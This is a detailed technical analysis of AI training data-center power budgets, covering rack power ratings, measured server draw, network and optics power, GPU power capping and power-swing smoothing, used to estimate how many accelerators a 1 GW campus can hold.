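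My best reading of these numbers would be 120 kW for sustained draw, with 132 kW reflecting what the power supplies can deliver.

Supermicro lists eight 33 kW power shelves with a "total power" of 132 kW, half their combined capacity, so the other half is presumably backup. The GB300 rack's 135 kW rating also fits a GB200 rack rating of 120 kW better than one of 132 kW. Introl's *GB200 NVL72 Deployment*, a data-center contractor's guide, puts the GB300 chip at 1.4 kW, 200 W more than the GB200, which adds 14.4 kW across 72 GPUs. That is close to the 15 kW difference between 135 kW and 120 kW, but far more than the 3 kW difference between 135 kW and 132 kW. If 120 kW is right, Epoch's 1.74 would fall to about 1.58.

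Vera Rubin has two ratings because Nvidia offers two power settings. Max-P has the highest GPU power, and Max-Q has the best performance per watt. *NVIDIA Unveils the Vera Rubin NVL72*, a trade-press summary by Philpot, gives about 190 kW per rack at Max-Q and 230 kW at Max-P. Nvidia's documentation gives 227 kW for Max-P.

The rack's power shelves are a poor guide to its consumption. According to *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching*, a Vera Rubin rack has four 110 kW shelves, one of them a spare. The other three can supply 330 kW, or 4.6 kW for each of the 72 GPUs, about 45% more than the Max-P rating. The same paper assumes that each switch tray draws 3.4 kW, twice what it assumes for the GB200. If so, the switches use about 425 W per GPU.

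Packing 72 GPUs into one rack doesn't by itself save much power per GPU. The B300 edition of Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes a rack of four eight-GPU servers that draws about 56 kW, or 1,750 W per GPU. That is slightly less than in the 72-GPU GB300 rack, which uses the same generation of GPU, though the chips may run at different power limits.

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are harder to compare. Epoch AI found no published TDP for Google's TPU v5p, and it applies the GB200's factor of 1.74 to servers that don't use Nvidia chips. For Trainium2, EPRI lists 400,000 chips and 450 MW of peak capacity in the first phase of Project Rainier, Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic. That is 1,125 W per chip, but the figure is for the site, so it can't be compared directly with the rack ratings above.

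### How much power servers draw in training

Servers generally draw less than their rating, even in demanding training runs. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured a server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with eight H100s and a rating of 10.2 kW. They took a reading every minute from the rack's power units, so the results include the CPUs, memory and fans as well as the GPUs.

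| Workload | Median power | Share of rating | Average GPU load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idle | 1.86 kW | 18% | Not reported |
| Image classifier, 512 images per batch | 4.68 kW | 46% | 36% |
| Image classifier, 4,096 images per batch | 6.26 kW | 61% | 77% |
| Language model | 7.92 kW | 78% | 93% |
| Stress test, GPUs only | 7.97 kW | 78% | 100% |
| Stress test, GPUs and CPUs | 8.43 kW | 83% | 100% |

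GPU load here is the share of time the chips are busy. It can be close to 100% while the chips perform far fewer FLOP/s than their peak.

The language-model test trained Llama 2, a model with 13 billion parameters, to answer questions about images for eight hours, and power peaked at 8.42 kW. Even the stress test, which loaded the GPUs, CPUs and memory together, never exceeded 8.48 kW, 17% below the rating. The image classifier drew less power with small batches but used more energy, 123 kWh instead of 30 kWh, because training took five times as long.

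A single server can't reproduce a large training run, because its GPUs never wait for data from other servers. Such waiting would tend to lower average power. Latif and colleagues also note that CPUs, memory and fans vary between manufacturers, so another H100 server could draw more or less power.

A follow-up, *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training* (2025), combined the Brookhaven measurements with public data from runs on one or more servers. Even intensive training averaged no more than 76% of the rated power, and energy estimates that relied on the rating were off by 27–37%. EPRI cites a similar estimate for AI servers, about 70% on average.

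Meta's planning numbers show the same gap. It budgeted 17.7 kW for a rack of 16 H100s, or 8.85 kW for every eight, slightly above the highest reading at Brookhaven. Its GB200 racks also had some spare power. After measuring a rack's power every three seconds while it trained a benchmark model, Ardestani and colleagues raised the limit on each GPU from 960 W to 1,020 W without exceeding the rack's power budget.

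Meta checked these readings from the racks' own power supplies against an oscilloscope and sensors on the upstream panels, and found them consistently too high. The 70th percentile of each minute's readings came closest to the panel sensors' measurements. The maximum reading from a rack's own power supplies may therefore overstate the rack's draw.

On the 1 GW campus, 590,000 H100s at 1,700 W each would sit in servers with a combined rating of about 750 MW. At the Brookhaven median for language-model training, those servers would draw about 585 MW, leaving about 165 MW of IT power unused. The total per H100 falls from 1,700 W to about 1,400 W if the 10.2 kW server rating is replaced with the 8.43 kW from the full stress test, while the other cluster equipment and the factor of 1.2 for cooling stay the same. An operator who planned around 1,400 W would need a way to limit the servers' power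 if they drew more.

### What counts as one accelerator

Nvidia's product names make it easy to miscount GPUs by a factor of two. A GB200 "superchip" contains one CPU and two B200 GPUs, so a GB200 NVL72 rack has 36 superchips and 72 GPUs. In Epoch AI's experience, reports of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs. At 2,083 W each, those GPUs need about 104 MW of IT power, while 50,000 superchips would need 208 MW. Nvidia's Vera Rubin superchips also have two GPUs and one CPU.

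Nvidia has also counted dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside a GPU, as GPUs. Blackwell and Rubin GPUs each have two large dies. In March 2025, Nvidia said it would name Rubin racks by the number of dies, which made the 72-GPU rack an "NVL144", but by January 2026 it was calling the same rack "NVL72" again. Dividing the rack's 190 kW by 144 gives 1,320 W per "GPU", half the real figure. Philpot also describes a different product, a 600 kW Rubin Ultra rack with 144 GPUs, planned for the second half of 2027. Each of its GPUs would account for about 4.2 kW.

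The number of GPUs per rack can vary within a generation too. Meta's GB200 racks hold 36, so dividing their power by 72 would give half the correct power per GPU.

Companies sometimes report H100-equivalents, which measure computing capacity in units of one H100, instead of the number of physical chips. According to Epoch AI, Meta planned to have 600,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2024, including other kinds of chips. At 1,700 W each, 600,000 actual H100s would need about 1 GW, but Meta's mix of chips could have needed much more or much less.

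## Power used by switches and optical links

The switches and optical links that connect the racks in a training cluster use power that a rack's power rating doesn't include. In a cluster of 100,000 GB300 GPUs, this network uses roughly 5–8% of IT power, depending mostly on how many tiers of switches it has. On the 1 GW campus, that is 43–68 MW.

### Why training needs a network

A frontier model is too large for one accelerator, and training on one would take far too long, so developers divide the work among many. In data parallelism, each group of accelerators holds a copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch. The groups combine their results before starting the next batch. Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers of the model to different accelerators. Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications within a layer and creates the most traffic of the three.

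Large runs are usually synchronous, so the accelerators work through each step together and all wait for the slowest transfer. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks that OpenAI and Microsoft use for their largest runs. In one job with 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical module briefly interrupted four links, three of them to servers in the job, and the whole run slowed by about 25% for a minute. An operator who saves power by shrinking the network therefore risks slowing every accelerator in the cluster.

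### Copper inside the rack, fiber outside

The scale-up network inside a rack is much faster than the scale-out network between racks. A Blackwell GPU can send 7.2 Tb/s to the other GPUs in its rack and, in the GB300 version, 800 Gb/s to the rest of the cluster, according to *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026).

Scale-up links use copper cables, which can carry signals at these speeds for only about two meters. Longer links need optical fiber, with a plug-in module called a transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia's *MMS4X00-NM-HGX 800Gbps Twin-port OSFP* data sheet gives a maximum power of 15 W for an 800 Gb/s module with a reach of 500 meters.

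Nvidia packs many GPUs into one rack so that it can connect them with copper and avoid the power these modules use. Carrying a GPU's 7.2 Tb/s of scale-up bandwidth over fiber would take nine modules at the GPU and nine at the switch, or 270 W per GPU. Rubin doubles that bandwidth, so it would need twice as many modules, or 540 W per GPU. With copper, most of the power for these links goes to the in-rack switches, which the rack's power rating already includes.

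### Two tiers or three

A non-blocking network lets every accelerator send at full speed at the same time, whichever accelerator it sends to. Each first-tier switch uses half its capacity for accelerators and half for links up to the next tier. For switches with *k* ports in *L* tiers, the largest possible non-blocking network has

2 × (*k* ÷ 2)^*L* accelerators.

A common Ethernet switch carries 51.2 Tb/s, enough for 64 ports of 800 Gb/s. Two tiers of these switches connect at most 2,048 accelerators and three tiers at most 65,536, so a cluster of 100,000 would need a fourth tier.

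Araujo and colleagues avoid a third tier of switches by dividing each 800 Gb/s link into eight 100 Gb/s links, which connect each accelerator to eight separate parallel networks, called planes. A switch with 64 ports at 800 Gb/s has 512 ports at 100 Gb/s, so two tiers can connect 131,072 accelerators. This design needs two-thirds of the optics and three-fifths of the switches that a three-tier network would need. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes the same approach for Nvidia's Ethernet products.

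The number of switches follows from the bandwidth. Data crossing a two-tier network can pass through three switches, so the switches need three times the accelerators' combined bandwidth. Each extra tier adds two more passes:

Switches = (2*L* − 1) × accelerators × link speed ÷ switch capacity

### A bill of parts for 100,000 accelerators

Nvidia's manual for its SN5610, a 51.2 Tb/s switch, gives a typical power of 900 W with passive copper cables and 2.08 kW with 64 optical modules, so optics account for more than half of the total (Nvidia's figures work out to about 18 W per module, presumably because the modules also add to the load on fans and power supplies). For a non-blocking, two-tier network with 800 Gb/s per accelerator:

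- First tier: 100,000 × 800 Gb/s ÷ 25.6 Tb/s facing the accelerators ≈ 3,125 switches
- Second tier: 100,000 × 800 Gb/s ÷ 51.2 Tb/s ≈ 1,563 switches
- Modules: 300,000 in the switches and 100,000 at the accelerators, or four per accelerator
- Switches with their modules: 4,688 × 2.08 kW ≈ 9.8 MW
- Modules at the accelerators: 100,000 × 15 W = 1.5 MW
- Total: about 11.3 MW, or 113 W per accelerator

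Patel and colleagues estimate that 200,000 GB300 GPUs on a three-tier network need 435 MW of IT power, or 2,175 W per GPU. The two-tier network uses about 5% of that.

This count assumes optical modules on every link. A site would need fewer if its first-tier switches were close enough to the servers to connect them with copper. The 1.5 MW at the accelerators may already be included in the rack's power rating, since Meta, for example, counts network cards and their optics as part of the rack.

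### What changes the total

Each Rubin GPU has 1.6 Tb/s of scale-out bandwidth, twice that of the GB300, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72*, chuanli11's summary of Nvidia's specifications. Switch bandwidth has doubled too, and Nvidia says the liquid-cooled version of its 102.4 Tb/s Spectrum-6 switch typically draws 3.3 kW with conventional modules. Nvidia's *800Gbps XDR (200G-PAM4) Transceivers, Copper Cables, and Fiber Parts List* gives 33.5 W for a 1.6 Tb/s module, a little over twice the power of an 800 Gb/s module.

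The table applies the same method to other networks for 100,000 accelerators. The shares are based on IT power of 2,175 W per GB300 and 3,010 W per Rubin GPU. The Rubin figure is the rack's 2,640 W per GPU at the lower power setting, plus 14% for other equipment.

| Network | Switches | Total power | Per accelerator | Share of IT power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 Gb/s, two tiers | 4,688 | 11.3 MW | 113 W | 5.2% |
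| 400 Gb/s, two tiers | 2,344 | 5.6 MW | 56 W | 2.6% |
| 800 Gb/s, two tiers, half the uplinks | 3,125 | 8.0 MW | 80 W | 3.7% |
| 800 Gb/s, three tiers | 7,813 | 17.8 MW | 178 W | 8.2% |
| 800 Gb/s, four tiers | 10,938 | 24.3 MW | 243 W | 11% |
| 1.6 Tb/s, two tiers | 4,688 | 18.8 MW | 188 W | 6.3% |
| 1.6 Tb/s, two tiers, transmit-retimed modules | 4,688 | 16.4 MW | 164 W | 5.5% |
| 1.6 Tb/s, two tiers, co-packaged optics | 4,688 | 12.5 MW | 125 W | 4.2% |

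**Link speed.** Within one generation of switches, power rises in proportion to bandwidth. Meta connected each GB200 at 800 Gb/s, twice the bandwidth in Nvidia's reference design, because it projected faster training in simulations. In a two-tier network, doubling the bandwidth adds 56 W per accelerator, which is worthwhile if it speeds up training by more than about 3%.

Two published figures support the three-tier row. Ardestani and colleagues budget 11.1 kW for switches per 72 GPUs in Meta's three-tier network, or 154 W per GPU. The row gives 163 W per GPU when the modules at the accelerators are excluded. Meta uses 5.75 switches per 72 GPUs, close to the formula's 5.6, although it distributes them unevenly among the tiers and doesn't give their capacity. Patel and colleagues put all networking at 9% of cluster power for GB300s on three tiers of InfiniBand, an alternative to Ethernet.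 The network that carries training traffic uses 86% of this, or about 168 W per GPU.

At a peak PUE of 1.2, the 1 GW campus has 833 MW of IT power, enough for about 383,000 GB300s. That is nearly three times as many as two tiers can connect, so a non-blocking network across the whole campus would need a third tier, which would use 65 W per accelerator, or 25 MW in total. The operator could instead build three two-tier clusters with lower-bandwidth links between them, and use most of that power for up to 12,000 more accelerators.

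**Oversubscription.** An oversubscribed network has less capacity between its tiers than the accelerators could use. Halving the uplinks cuts the number of switches by a third, but accelerators under different first-tier switches can then communicate at only half speed if they all send at once. This saves 33 W per accelerator, or 1.5% of IT power, so even a small slowdown in training would cancel the benefit.

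Rail-based designs also save switches. Each rail connects accelerators that hold the same position in their servers, and the network provides much less capacity between rails. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a cluster that uses this layout to reduce the number of switches, with slightly lower performance unless the training software avoids traffic between rails.

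### Linear-drive and co-packaged optics

In a conventional switch, the electrical signal travels 15–30 cm from the switch chip to a module at the front panel and degrades on the way. A digital signal processor in the module cleans up the signal before the module converts it to light. Patel and colleagues estimate that this processor uses about half of an 800 Gb/s module's power.

Linear-drive optics remove the signal processor and let the switch chip drive the optical parts directly. For a three-tier GB300 cluster, Patel and colleagues estimate that linear drive would cut transceiver power by 36% and total network power by 16%, or about 1.4% of cluster power. Transmit-retimed modules keep signal processing in only one direction, which lowers the Spectrum-6 switch's power from 3.3 kW to 2.79 kW.

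Co-packaged optics put the conversion next to the switch chip, so the signal travels only tens of millimeters. In *Scaling Power-Efficient AI Factories with NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics*, Nvidia advertises a fivefold reduction in power per 1.6 Tb/s port, which would cut a conventional module's 33.5 W to 6.7 W. Patel and colleagues estimate 8–10 W for the same bandwidth in Nvidia's co-packaged InfiniBand switch. They also cite a test by Meta in which a conventional 800 Gb/s module used about 15 W and the optics in a co-packaged switch from Broadcom, an Nvidia competitor, used 5.4 W, a reduction by a factor of 2.8.

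The saving shrinks as the comparison takes in more equipment:

| What the comparison covers | Conventional | Co-packaged | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 1.6 Tb/s port, Nvidia's claim | Not stated | Not stated | 80% |
| Optics for 800 Gb/s, estimate for Nvidia's InfiniBand switch | 16–17 W | 4–5 W | 73% |
| Optics for 800 Gb/s, Meta's test of a Broadcom switch | 15 W | 5.4 W | 65% |
| A 102.4 Tb/s Ethernet switch, typical power | 3.3 kW | 1.96 kW | 41% |
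| A 115.2 Tb/s InfiniBand switch, maximum power | 7.0 kW | 4.3 kW | 39% |
| The whole network of a three-tier GB300 cluster, estimate | | | 23% |
| The whole three-tier GB300 cluster, estimate | | | 2% |

The two switch comparisons come from Nvidia's own manuals, including the one for its InfiniBand line. A large improvement in the optics reduces the cluster's power only slightly, because the switch chip still draws power and the modules at the accelerators stay in place.

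Lambda's *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us* gives a much higher estimate. The cloud company calculates that using co-packaged switches in a cluster of 41,472 GB300s would free 4,392 kW, enough for 3,137 more GPUs, or 7.6%. But it divides the saving by the GPU's own 1,400 W, and each extra GPU also needs power for its share of a server, a rack and a network. At 2,175 W per GPU, the saving would support about 2,000 more.

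Lambda's estimate of the saving per switch is probably too high as well, because it compares 3.95 kW for the co-packaged switch with the conventional switch's maximum of 7.0 kW. The conventional switch typically draws 2.9 kW without optics, and 72 optical modules at 33.5 W each would bring it to about 5.3 kW. The saving would then be 1.4 kW per switch, or 47 W per GPU, which is close to the 2% that Patel and colleagues estimate.

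On the 1 GW campus, a 2% power saving is enough to run about 8,000 more GB300s. In the table of networks above, co-packaged switches save 63 W per Rubin GPU in a two-tier network. Across the same campus, that is enough to run about 6,000 more Rubin GPUs.

Patel and colleagues give a larger saving of 4% of cluster power, enough for about 16,000 GB300s, if co-packaged switches also let the operator cut the network from three tiers to two. Much of that saving comes from removing a tier, which the operator can also do with conventional modules by splitting the links into planes.

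Power savings alone are therefore a weak reason to adopt co-packaged optics. In Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026), Meta's Drew Alduino described more than 50 million device-hours of tests in which co-packaged optics looked more reliable than plug-in modules. But when co-packaged optics fail, they can disable a larger part of the cluster and take longer to fix. Patel and colleagues expect limited adoption of the first co-packaged scale-out switches, so plug-in modules are the safer assumption for a campus that opens in 2026.

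Optical links could use more power if they spread to the scale-up network. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, expect Nvidia to keep copper inside its racks through the Rubin Ultra generation in 2027. They also expect a low-volume system that joins eight racks of 72 GPUs with co-packaged optics. If fiber carried a Rubin GPU's full scale-up bandwidth at the 5.4 W per 800 Gb/s that Meta measured, the optics alone would use nearly 200 W per GPU, more than the entire two-tier scale-out network uses per GPU.

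### Epoch AI's factor of 1.14

Epoch AI estimates a data center's total IT power by multiplying the power of its AI servers by 1.14 for every type of chip. The factor is based on expert consultation and Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 NVL72. It covers the IT equipment outside the AI servers, such as scale-out switches and their optical modules, storage, ordinary CPU servers and management machines. The network is the largest part of this added power. The factor excludes the scale-up switches and everything that PUE covers.

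For a GB200 rack rated at 132 kW, 14% is about 257 W per GPU. A scale-out network uses 56 W of this at 400 Gb/s with two tiers of switches, or 178 W at 800 Gb/s with three tiers. That leaves about 201 W or 79 W per GPU for everything else.

Meta's plan has a higher ratio, about 1.21. Its scale-out switches add 11% to the power of the GPU racks, and supporting services such as storage and data processing add about 10%. The ratio is higher partly because Meta caps its GPUs below their rated power, which makes the denominator smaller. The switches and supporting services use about 290 W per GPU, not far above Epoch's 257 W, and Meta's network has twice the bandwidth of the reference design.

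Other clusters have ratios above and below 1.14. Patel and colleagues estimate 435 MW for 200,000 GB300s, which is 1.16 times the racks' combined rating of 375 MW. Nvidia's plan for 1,016 H100s gives a ratio of 1.09, but a cluster that small doesn't need the upper tiers of a 100,000-GPU network. Using 1.09 instead of 1.14 would raise the number of accelerators on a campus by about 5%, and using 1.21 would lower it by about 6%.

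At the lower power setting, 14% of a Rubin GPU's share of rack power is 370 W, about twice what the two-tier 1.6 Tb/s network uses per GPU. The 14% factor therefore still leaves reasonable room for storage and other servers, even though the network is twice as fast as in the previous generation.

### Links between buildings and campuses

Longer links add little power within a campus. A module with a reach of 10 km uses at most 17 W, according to Nvidia's *MMS4X90-NR 800Gbps* data sheet, 2 W more than the 500-meter version. If every link between the two tiers of the 100,000-accelerator network used 10 km modules, the cluster would draw 0.4 MW more, or 4 W per accelerator.

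Links between distant campuses also use little power compared with the computers they connect. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern US. A 4,800 km fiber ring joins the sites and carries 6 petabits per second between neighbors, enough to synchronize a 72-trillion-parameter model in under a quarter of a second. Epoch estimated that each site would need 240 switches of 51.2 Tb/s for these links, but calculated only their cost, not their power use.

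At 2.08 kW each, the 240 switches and their modules would draw about 0.5 MW per site. The real figure would be higher, because modules that reach hundreds of kilometers need more power than short-range ones, some ports have to connect to equipment inside the site, and the fiber needs amplifiers along the way. Even at three times as much, 1.5 MW, the switches and links needed to split a run among several campuses would use only 0.5% of the smallest site's 300 MW.

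## How many accelerators a fixed power budget can hold

A campus with a 1 GW grid connection could hold about 232,000 Vera Rubin GPUs if its operator reserved enough power to run every rack at its highest setting, or 400,000 under Nvidia's most aggressive plan. The difference depends mostly on how much of the reserved power the racks use, and a large training run uses more of it than most other work.

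### Reserved power and actual draw

The cautious way to fill a site is to add racks until their combined maximum draw reaches the site's power limit. But average draw is usually much lower, at 60–80% of capacity in Epoch AI's estimate. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) gives 50–80% for the largest planned sites, depending on PUE, how much of the floor holds running equipment, and how busy that equipment is. In SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia goes after AI factory efficiency with Vera Rubin's power-first design* (2026), Nvidia vice president Charlie Boyle said that a site with a gigawatt of reserved power probably uses about 600 MW.

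An operator can leave this gap unused or fill it with more chips. The gap is smaller during a big training run, though, because yearly averages include idle time and maintenance. Uptime Institute's *Capacity allocation and the next generation of AI-era KPIs* (2026) notes that training clusters often run near their peak power for long periods.

Nvidia's *Maximizing AI Factory Performance per Watt with NVIDIA DSX MaxLPS* gives a breakdown in which only 60 MW out of 100 MW does useful AI work. Cooling and other overhead take 20 MW, losses inside the racks take 10 MW, and failures, restarts and saving copies of the model account for another 10 MW. The remaining 40 MW is not spare power for more chips, because the site draws the 30 MW for overhead and rack losses, and the other 10 MW is mostly lost time. Nvidia counts unused power reserved for racks separately. The 20 MW of overhead implies a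 PUE of 1.25, which is Nvidia's figure for Blackwell. At the 1.1 it gives for Vera Rubin, overhead would be about 9 MW.

### Lowering each chip's power limit

Operators can fit in more chips by limiting each one to less than its maximum power. Most of a chip's power goes into switching transistors, and this part is proportional to the clock frequency times the square of the voltage. A faster clock also needs a higher voltage. If voltage rises in proportion to frequency, switching power grows with the cube of frequency, so a 10% slower clock would cut it by about 27%. Real savings are smaller because the chip needs a minimum voltage to work and some of its power, such as leakage, doesn't depend on the clock.

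*PACER* (Jain, Morris and colleagues, 2026) describes how a GPU's firmware adjusts the clock and voltage every few milliseconds to run the chip as fast as its power limit allows. Power can still briefly spike above the limit. On an AMD MI300X running AI workloads, about 80% of the spikes above the chip's rating stayed below 1.2 times the rating, and the worst reached 1.7 times. An industry specification allows twice the rating for 20 microseconds, as long as average power over a second stays within the rating.

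When a chip is waiting for data from memory or from other chips, lowering its compute clock slows training only a little. Power limits on Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, lower the compute clock and leave the memory clock almost unchanged. On the GB200, Ardestani and colleagues found that memory bandwidth stays constant as the power limit is lowered to 1,000 W but is 15% lower at 800 W.

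Meta's engineers used simulations of large training runs to choose the limit for their 150 MW cluster. The table shows what they projected for a fixed power budget, with more GPUs installed as the limit falls:

| Limit per GPU | Cut in GPU power | Speed per GPU | Speed of the whole cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,200 W | None | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 W | 16.7% | 95% | 109% |
| 900 W | 25% | 88% | 106% |

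The cluster is fastest with a power limit of around 1,000 W per GPU, because every extra GPU also needs power for its share of switches, CPUs and network equipment, and a lower limit doesn't reduce that power. Meta chose 960 W, which in its plan raised the number of GPUs by 16%, from 74,000 to 86,000, and slowed each GPU by about 4%. It eventually installed about 83,000, partly because of limits on the size of the network.

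An H100's 700 W is about half of the 1,389 W of IT power behind each chip, so cutting chip power by 10% frees only about 5% of the IT budget. The cut is worthwhile if the chip slows by less than 5%. In other words, the percentage cut in power has to be more than about twice the percentage loss in speed. For a GB200, which is rated at 1,200 W and needs 2,083 W of IT power, the ratio has to be above 1.7. Meta's projections exceed this, with ratios of 3.3 at 1,000 W and 2.1 at 900 W.

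Measurements on H200s look worse. Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, made 131 training runs on up to 32 GPUs, with limits from 200 W to 700 W. For each job, they averaged the ratio of the power saved to the speed lost:

| Type of job | Jobs | Median ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense models, which use all their parameters for every piece of text | 14 | 1.27 |
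| Mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters at a time), initial training | 7 | 1.43 |
| Mixture-of-experts models, fine-tuning of an already trained model | 4 | 2.10 |

By these averages, a site full of H200s would have lower total training speed if it capped its chips' power during initial training, the stage that uses the most computation. But the averages include very low power limits, where chips slow down sharply. When Colangelo and colleagues left out the 300 W and 400 W limits, the ratio rose by a median of 11%. Each run lasted only half an hour, and the power readings covered only the GPUs.

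Mild power caps of 15–20% therefore look worthwhile on rack-scale systems like the GB200, where the chip accounts for more of the total power. Deep caps probably aren't worthwhile for initial training. In either case, the gain in computation is much smaller than the gain in the number of chips.

### Sharing power between racks

Data centers deliver power through a tree of equipment. At Meta's site, main switchboards of about 3 MW feed smaller switchboards, which feed panels rated at 197.5 kW, which feed the racks. Oversubscription means connecting equipment whose combined rating exceeds the upstream capacity, on the assumption that it won't all peak at once. Meta planned for 8% oversubscription.

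How many accelerators an operator can fit within a fixed power budget depends on the workload. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from cloud data centers that found about 21% headroom for inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, but only about 3% for training. Inference servers receive requests at different times, so some can be busy while others are less busy, whereas the GPUs in a training run all work on the same step.

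Power also goes unused when some switchboards have more to spare than others. The main switchboards at Meta's site had an average of 160 kW to spare, or 100 W per GPU, but 13% of them had less than 50 kW. Since a run can only go as fast as its slowest GPU, the switchboard with the least to spare sets the safe power limit for every GPU. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that this imbalance leaves 5–10% of the power unused. Moving storage and other supporting racks would help, but moving GPU racks would mean laying the fiber again.

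Meta recovers some of this power with software called Dimmer, which averages each power device's load over seven seconds. When the load nears 97% of the device's limit, Dimmer gradually lowers the power limits of the GPUs it supplies, starting with less important jobs. This lets the operator set higher GPU power limits in normal conditions without risking a tripped breaker. For a given run, taking a little power from every GPU is better than taking a lot from a few.

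On a Meta cluster planned around training, limiting each GPU to 960 W instead of 1,200 W and buying more GPUs increased throughput by about 10%. Raising the limit to 1,020 W after measuring the racks' real power added about 2%, and Dimmer added about 2% more.

### Nvidia's 40,000 GPUs per 100 MW

Vera Rubin's Max-P (highest power) and Max-Q (best performance per watt) settings are fixed limits. Nvidia's newer framework, MaxLPS ("Maximum Land Power Shell"), adds 45°C water cooling and software that moves unused power between racks every few seconds. Nvidia's overview gives an example of 400 GPUs per megawatt at a PUE of 1.1, or 40,000 per 100 MW, which is 2.5 kW of site power per GPU. Nvidia calls this example an illustrative inference scenario and notes that Vera Rubin testing is still in progress.

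The company says MaxLPS can fit up to 40% more GPUs on a site, and the rack ratings suggest where that number comes from. At a PUE of 1.1, a megawatt of site power leaves 909 kW for IT equipment. Ignoring equipment outside the racks, that is enough for 288 GPUs in racks Nvidia rates at 227 kW for Max-P, and 400 GPUs would be 39% more. At about 190 kW per rack, the Max-Q setting would allow 344 GPUs without power sharing. So roughly half of the increase comes from a lower fixed power limit, and the rest needs power sharing.

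Nvidia tested MaxLPS on inference workloads. In a GB200 rack, MaxLPS cut the reserved power from 125 kW to 90 kW without losing throughput, which allows 39% more racks on the same power. In a Vera Rubin rack, it cut the reserved power from 136 kW to 101 kW, which allows 35% more. The 136 kW starting point is well below the rack's 190 kW Max-Q rating, and Nvidia doesn't explain why. The Vera Rubin result is therefore weak evidence of how much power the same rack would need in training.

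Inference can leave much of a GPU's rated power unused. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) found that 700 W GPUs generating text for one request at a time drew 150–215 W, whether the power limit was 280 W or 700 W, because they spent most of the time waiting for memory. With large batches of long responses, the GPUs drew close to 700 W for some models.

Training GPUs would have to run at very low power to reach 2.5 kW each. At Max-Q, a Rubin GPU draws about 1,800 W, and its share of the other equipment in the rack draws about 840 W. Nvidia's example allows 2,270 W of IT power per GPU. Subtracting the 840 W leaves about 1,430 W for the chip, 20% below its Max-Q level. If the 2,270 W also has to cover the network, storage and other equipment outside the rack, the chip gets about 1,150 W. Slowing chips that much would probably cancel most of the benefit of having more of them.

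Nvidia's planning advice is consistent with this. Nvidia recommends building the space, cooling and network for the full MaxLPS count, but says a site that runs mostly training at first may have to start with fewer racks and add more as its work shifts toward inference.

### Power swings in synchronized training

Each step of a training run has a phase of heavy calculation, followed by a phase in which the GPUs exchange results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that a GPU's power can be close to its TDP in the first phase and close to idle in the second. In a large run, tens of thousands of GPUs go through these phases at the same time, so the total swing can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts.

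All the racks in a training run pause at the same time, so none can use the large amount of power the others free up. A second job could use it only if it could start and stop within about a second. The site therefore has to reserve enough power for the calculation phase, even though its average draw is lower. Different racks' peaks are only a few milliseconds apart, which is too little to fill pauses that can last a good part of a second.

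The swings can also cause problems for the grid. In the run that Choukse and colleagues analyzed, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Long transmission lines and nearby groups of generators can resonate in this range, while the shafts of large turbines resonate at about 7 cycles per second and above. In January 2019, an oscillation of only about 200 MW at a faulty power plant in Florida spread across the grid. Utilities may limit how fast a data center's load can rise or fall, how far it can change in a short time, and how much it can vary at particular frequencies.

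The swings can be smoothed by running extra calculations to keep the GPUs busy during pauses, by having the chip hold its power above a minimum, or by storing energy in the rack and releasing it when needed.

| Method | Loss of training speed | Extra energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firefly, software that runs extra matrix multiplications when activity drops (Choukse and colleagues) | Under 5% | Wasted during pauses; no total given |
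| Meta's software, which is always on (Ardestani and colleagues) | Under 3% | Up to nearly 800 W per GPU during pauses |
| GB200's built-in minimum, set to 90% of TDP (Choukse and colleagues, simulated) | Not measured | 10.5% |
| Energy storage in the rack (Choukse and colleagues) | Little or none expected | Little or none expected |

Wasted energy doesn't directly reduce the number of GPUs a site can hold, because the extra power fills dips in power draw without raising the peak. It mainly raises the electricity bill. Using 10.5% more energy would add at most about $40 million to the roughly $380 million that the 1 GW campus would pay for a 100-day run. A 3–5% loss of speed matters more because it reduces training compute by 3–5%.

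The GPU's built-in power minimum may not be enough for a utility that strictly limits power swings. The minimum can be set no higher than 90% of TDP, and the limit on brief peaks no lower than 110%, so a GPU's power can still vary by 20% of TDP. A 100 MW job whose utility allows only a 10 MW swing would need additional smoothing. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining smoothing on the GPU with energy storage in the rack.

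Storage is the only method that could make room for more chips in a training campus, because it can charge during pauses and supply part of the power during calculation. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies with built-in capacitors that cut peak draw from the grid by 30% while a rack trained a language model. It suggests that operators could reserve power closer to the average and install more racks.

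I would not expect this to make room for 30% more racks. The capacitors hold 65 joules per GPU, which would run a 1,400 W chip for less than a twentieth of a second. That is enough to absorb fast spikes but not a half-second pause, and operators like Meta already don't reserve power for very short spikes. Larger storage could do more. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that uses rack-level energy storage to keep power swings within grid limits, without changing the training software or wasting energy. The prototype is rated at 10 kW, less than a tenth of the power of one GB200 rack.

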